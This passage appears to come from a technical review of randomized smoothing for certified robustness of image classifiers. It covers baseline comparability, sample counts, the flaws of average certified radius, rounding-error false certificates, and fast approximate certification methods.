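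The baseline figures are also hard to trust. The row for plain smoothing lists Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results at half the correct radius. At σ = 0.5, for example, it has 36.8% at radius 0.5 and nothing at radius 1, whereas Cohen and colleagues certified 46% and 37% at those radii. This error accounts for the largest gain that Dhar and colleagues claim on ImageNet, 32.7 points at radius 1.5, where plain smoothing certifies 29%. They also credit SLL with 39.1% at radius 1, which would be far more than the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies. An SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters reached only 12.0% on Tiny-ImageNet at less than half that radius.

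## How far the published numbers can be compared

Carlini and colleagues copied the baselines in their ImageNet table from the original papers, which is common practice in this field. A table assembled this way mixes results from different test images, sample counts, networks and training data. These were the conditions behind five of the ImageNet results:

| Method | Test images | Margin, in points | Noisy samples | Networks | Extra data |
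|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained ResNet-50, 2019 | 500 | 4.4 | 100,000 | One ResNet-50 | No |
| Boosting, 2021 | 500 | 4.4 | 100,000 | Three ResNet-50s | No |
| One-step diffusion denoising, 2022 | 1,000 | 3.1 | 10,000 | 857 million parameters | Yes |
| DensePure, 2022 | 500 | 4.4 | 10,000 | 857 million parameters | Yes |
| LiResNet, 2023 | 50,000 | 0.4 | None | 86 million parameters | No |

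The margin is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, which is about 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) for a certified accuracy p on n images. Here p = 0.5, meaning the classifier certifies half of the images.

### Test images and reruns

The margin of error for a difference between two classifiers is wider than for a single classifier, at about 6 points if each is tested on its own 500 images. It is narrower if they share the same images, because both tend to succeed on the easy ones. For example, it is about 2.8 points if they disagree on 50 of the same 500 images. But computing this narrower margin requires results for each image, which a table of percentages does not contain. The 14-point gain of 2022 at radius 0.5 is clearly real, because its margin is only about 5 points even when calculated as if the test images were separate. A lead of two or three points over another paper's figure may be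 sampling error.

Results also vary between teams that run the same method. Two later papers reran one-step diffusion denoising with BEiT-Large at σ = 0.5 to serve as their baseline. Together with the original, that gives three sets of certified accuracies, in per cent:

| Source of the figures | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2022 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 |
| Rerun for DensePure, 2022 | 71.8 | 59.8 | 47.0 |
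| Rerun for dual smoothing, 2026 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 |

The 12-point spread at radius 1.5 is too large to come from sampling error alone. Small differences in image cropping or in the exact BEiT weights might explain the rest. The spread is larger than most of the gains reported since 2022, so a gain of less than about ten points is convincing only if one team ran both methods.

### The number of noisy samples

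With a failure probability of 0.001, the sampling ceiling is about 3.20σ for 10,000 samples and 3.81σ for 100,000. Having fewer samples also makes it harder to certify radii just below the ceiling. The next table gives the approximate number of votes that may go to other labels:

| Radius | Required p_A | Wrong votes allowed in 10,000 | Wrong votes allowed in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 84.1% | 1,474 (14.7%) | 15,509 (15.5%) |
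| 2σ | 97.7% | 182 (1.8%) | 2,130 (2.1%) |
| 3σ | 99.87% | 3 (0.03%) | 100 (0.10%) |
| 3.5σ | 99.98% | Impossible | 9 (0.01%) |

The sample count hardly matters at 1σ and 2σ, but at 3σ the smaller sample allows less than a third of the error rate that the larger one does. This affects the 13.1% that Carlini and colleagues certified at radius 3.0 with σ = 1.0 and 10,000 samples, compared with 23.4% for DRT. They do not state their failure probability, but they say they follow Cohen and colleagues, who used 0.001. The exact value matters little here, since even 0.01 would allow only five wrong votes instead of three.

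Drawing 100,000 samples instead of 10,000 would probably have raised certified accuracy at radius 3.0 by about 4 points, to 17%. This estimate uses an image's exact radius, meaning the radius it would get if its vote share were known exactly. With σ = 1.0 and 10,000 samples, CERTIFY has an even chance of certifying an image at 3.0 if its exact radius is 3.38. With 100,000 samples, an exact radius of 3.09 is enough. The smaller sample therefore shifts the result by about 0.29 along the accuracy curve, which falls by roughly 13 points per unit of radius between radii 2 and 3.

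The same calculation predicts that the noise-trained ResNet-50 of 2019 would lose about 1.5 points with 10,000 samples instead of 100,000. This seems about right, since Zhang and colleagues measured 10.4% for such a network with 10,000 samples, while Cohen and colleagues had 12% with 100,000. Sample count could therefore explain around 4 of the 10 points by which diffusion denoising trailed DRT, and about half of the gap to SmoothAdv. The rest must have another explanation, perhaps that the denoiser invents details. At radius 0.5 and σ = 0.25, the extra samples would have made almost no difference.

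### Noise levels, training data and model size

Most ImageNet papers test σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and report the best result at each radius. This compares two methods fairly if both use the same three levels. Carlini and colleagues point out that earlier work stopped at three levels because of the computation required, while a diffusion model can handle others without further training. Intermediate levels might well raise their results. At radius 1.5, they certified 38.1% of images with σ = 0.5, which requires a p_A of 99.87%, and 35.5% with σ = 1.0, which requires 93.3%. Using σ = 0.75 would require a p_A of 97.7% and add less noise than σ = 1.0, which could be a better compromise than either.

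The effects of training data and model size are harder to separate, because BEiT-Large has both more parameters than a ResNet-50 (305 million against about 26 million) and more pre-training. On CIFAR-10, extra data helped SmoothAdv mainly at small radii. If the same is true on ImageNet, extra data helps the diffusion methods most at small radii, where their lead is largest.

### The case against average certified radius

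Papers on training methods in 2020 and 2021 often based their claims on average certified radius (ACR), which reduces the curve of certified accuracy against radius to one number. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences. Ten of them changed the base network and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR, although their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

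The first argument against the average certified radius (ACR) is a theorem that a classifier can reach an arbitrarily high ACR without learning anything. If a classifier returns the same label for every image, that label wins every vote, so each image of that class gets the largest radius the samples allow. That radius, and therefore the ACR, grows without limit as the number of samples grows.

The sample count can also reverse a ranking. Sun and colleagues take a test set with two equally common classes and σ = 1, and compare this constant classifier with one that gives the correct label 90% of the votes on every image. The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 samples (0.565 against 0.544), the lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909) or any larger number. This is not a practical problem on ImageNet, where the constant classifier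 would be right on one image in a thousand and its ACR with 100,000 samples would be about 0.004σ.

The average certified radius (ACR) gives the most weight to images that are already easy to certify. It depends on p_A, the probability that the base classifier labels an image correctly under noise. Raising one image's p_A from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the ACR as raising another's from 0 to 76%. A small increase in p_A near 100% can count over 1,000 times as much as the same increase on a hard image, and an image whose p_A stays below 50% adds nothing.

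Sun and colleagues then checked whether training methods had come to favour easy images. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, they measured how strongly each image influenced the network's weights during training. Under plain noise training, easy images (p_A above one half) had 0.45 times as much influence as hard ones (p_A below one half). The ratio was 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS, a 2023 method that uses different losses for easy and hard images. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, all the specialized methods also left more images with a p_A close to zero than plain noise training did.

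To see how far a preference for easy images could go by itself, they made three changes to plain noise training:

1. After a warm-up period, discard every training image whose p_A is below a threshold.
2. Show the remaining images more often the larger their estimated radius is, updating the estimate every ten epochs from 16 noisy copies.
3. If the network labels a noisy copy correctly, search for nearby noise of the same length that makes it fail, and train on that.

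On CIFAR-10, this recipe had a higher ACR than all the earlier methods they compared at each of the three noise levels. On ImageNet, it recovered most of the progress in ACR since 2019:

| σ | ACR, noise training only | ACR, easy images favoured | Best earlier ACR | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 0.733 | 0.842 | 0.846 | 96% |
| 1.00 | 0.875 | 1.042 | 1.071 | 85% |

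The experiment shows that a higher ACR need not mean better robustness across the whole test set. It is weaker evidence that favouring easy images must harm the others. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS has the same clean accuracy as plain noise training, 43.6%, and certifies more images at every radius listed, including 20.2% against 12.2% at radius 3.0. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the first two changes alone left clean accuracy almost unchanged (68.5%, compared with 68.7%) and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 23.7% to 32.4%. Adding the search for harmful noise then lowered clean accuracy to 59.3%. At σ = 1.0, though, the first two changes alone lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points.

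Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. If every paper uses the same sample count and failure probability, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius, as most of the diffusion papers do. Otherwise, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A, estimated from a large number of samples, such as 100,000. One classifier is then better than another at a given noise level if, for every value from 50% to 100%, it has more images with a p_A at least that high. At a fixed noise level, this distribution contains the same information as the accuracy curve, but readers can also use it to calculate the certified accuracy for any other sample count. With this distribution, the figure for diffusion denoising at radius 3.0 could have been calculated instead of estimated as above.

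### Classes that disappear under noise

Average certified radius can also fall when σ rises, which *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* traces to the shape of the classes. High-dimensional noise has a nearly constant length, so a class can disappear abruptly as σ rises. Suppose the base classifier returns the correct label only within a distance of 100 of an ImageNet photograph. It will label nearly all noisy copies of the photograph correctly at σ = 0.25, where the noise has a length of about 97, but almost none at σ = 0.26, where the length is about 101.

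*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyzes how the certified radius depends on the noise level σ for classes that occupy a bounded region or a cone. As σ grows, the certified radius at a point on the cone's axis first increases, because the formula multiplies by σ, then shrinks to zero as the region in which the class wins the vote disappears. For a bounded region, the largest radius that any σ can certify falls as the number of dimensions rises. In the paper's experiments, the average certified radius peaked at a σ between 0.50 and 1.00.

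For plain noise training on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues list average certified radii (ACRs) of 0.486, 0.562 and 0.534 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, with the peak at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, the ACR is still rising at σ = 1.0, perhaps because larger images tolerate more noise. Narrow classes should disappear first as the noise increases, but an overall accuracy such as 44% at σ = 1.0 does not show which classes have disappeared.

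### Rounding errors and false certificates

The proofs behind all these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for adversarial examples in the gap that rounding can open between the true radius and the computed one. Their attack moves the input almost exactly the certified distance towards the nearest point on the classifier's decision boundary, then tries thousands of neighbouring points that differ only in the last digits. In one case, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful perturbation had a computed length of 333.6087764918924.

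The attack by Jin and colleagues broke certificates that should never fail. For an ordinary small network on MNIST, an exact solver wrongly approved 1,531 of the 9,671 adversarial examples they found, or 16%. These tests used the computer's calculation of a perturbation's length, which has its own rounding error. Jin and colleagues also required the true length to lie within the radius, but tested this only on linear classifiers. On MNIST, the stricter requirement lowered the attack's success rate from at most 23% to at most 0.16%.

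Jin and colleagues also report success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing, but rounding is probably not the main cause. The 21% came from σ = 7 and 100 noisy samples. With 10,000 samples the rate fell to 4.8%, and with 10,000 samples at σ = 1 it was 0.05%. Taking more samples reduces the random variation in a vote but would not reduce rounding errors. The attack tried 1,000 perturbed versions of each image. If the correct label's true share is 60%, it loses a vote of 100 samples about 2% of the time, so it would almost certainly lose at least one of 1,000 independent votes. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the method's permitted failure probability.

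Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, found a more serious problem, in which the false radius is far too large. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value *a*, it rounds the sum, and the last digits of the result depend on *a*. They built a base classifier that detects this by subtracting *a* from the noisy value and adding it back. It returns class 1 if the result equals the original noisy value and class 0 otherwise.

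At a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy values passed, and a simple confidence bound certified class 1 within a radius of 1.26. The tighter bound that CERTIFY uses would give 1.9. But the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at a pixel value of 0, which is only 0.82 away, because just 46% of the noisy values passed there. The proof fails because it assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap. In rounded arithmetic, most individual pixel values can come from either image, but over thousands of pixels almost every noisy copy can be matched to the image it came from.

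The same trick produced a classifier that is certified at radius 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could add such a component to an ordinary network and have it act only near the images of a known test set. There is no sign that ordinary networks do anything similar by accident.

Voráček and Hein's repair makes rounding part of the base classifier. The classifier rounds every noisy pixel value to a whole number of grey levels, which erases the trace. The rounded values form a finite list with known probabilities, so one can draw them directly using random integers instead of adding rounded noise to the image. The original theorem then applies, and the only remaining assumption is that the random bits are fair.

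On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary procedure and the one repaired for rounding errors differed by at most 0.4 points at any radius. Rounding is therefore no reason to distrust the published accuracies, but a certificate meant to hold against a dishonest supplier needs the repair. With 10,000 samples, the repair increased the time to certify an ImageNet image from 8.65 to 8.67 seconds when the same noise was reused for all images, and to 129 seconds when fresh noise was drawn for each. Reusing noise keeps each certificate valid at its stated confidence, but certificates for different images may then fail together.

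### The time a certificate takes

Published times come from different hardware and networks, so only the large differences in this table are meaningful:

| Method | Noisy samples | Hardware | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | None | – | About 1 millisecond |
| ResNet-50, repaired procedure | 10,000 | One V100 | 8.67 seconds |
| ResNet-50, 2019 | 100,000 | – | 110 seconds |
| ViT-B/16, 2026 | 100,000 | A100 | 123.5 seconds |
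| Boosting, three ResNet-50s | 100,000 | Two cards | 189 seconds |
| One-step denoising with ResNet-50 | 10,000 | One RTX A6000 | 564 seconds |
| DiffSmooth with ResNet-50 | 10,000 | One RTX A6000 | 776 seconds |
| DensePure, estimated | 10,000 | One RTX A6000 | 61 hours |

Adaptive sampling saves time by stopping once the result is clear. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed a 2024 adaptive method whose confidence bounds remain valid whenever sampling stops. It took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5, with nearly the same certified accuracy.

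Other methods predict the vote counts instead of sampling them. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), by Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, trains a second network to do this. The predicted radius was larger than the sampled one on 19% to 23% of test images, by an average of 27% to 37%. A user cannot tell which images these are, so the prediction is not a certificate.

The Laplace-bridged method of Lin and colleagues still draws 100,000 random samples, but not from the network. It works as follows:

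1. Run the network once on the clean image. Record the features in its last layer but one, and compute how they respond to small changes in the image.
2. Assume that this response stays the same for all noise. The class scores of the noisy copies then follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on the clean scores. Its spread depends on σ, the measured response and an allowance for uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
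3. Replace this distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities that add up to one. A formula known as the Laplace bridge gives its parameters.
4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the predicted class has the highest probability. Compute a lower confidence bound from this count and insert it into the usual formula for the radius.

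Drawing these lists takes far less computation than running the network. The method took 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image on an A100. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, it cut the time for a CIFAR-10 image from 691 seconds to 1.4.

The confidence bound in step 4 covers the random error in sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires the real votes. Lin and colleagues do bound the error of step 3 when the scores vary little, but they do not compute this bound for any image or subtract it from the radius. If the real p_A were one percentage point below an estimate of 99.9%, the radius would fall from 3.09σ to 2.29σ.

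Nothing bounds the error of step 2, which is probably much larger. The linear approximation holds only for small changes, and noise at σ = 0.5 is large.

The Laplace-bridged method's own results show how large the combined error is. For networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, ordinary sampling found a certifiable majority for the correct label on 0.4% of ImageNet images, while the Laplace-bridged method gave a figure of 67.0%. Both figures are meant to describe a vote over noisy copies, but only ordinary sampling counts the votes. The method's reported 46.5% at radius 1 therefore does not belong in a table of certified accuracies. The guarantee also does not cover the label the method outputs, because that label comes from the scores on the clean image, which an attacker can change as easily as those of any undefended network.
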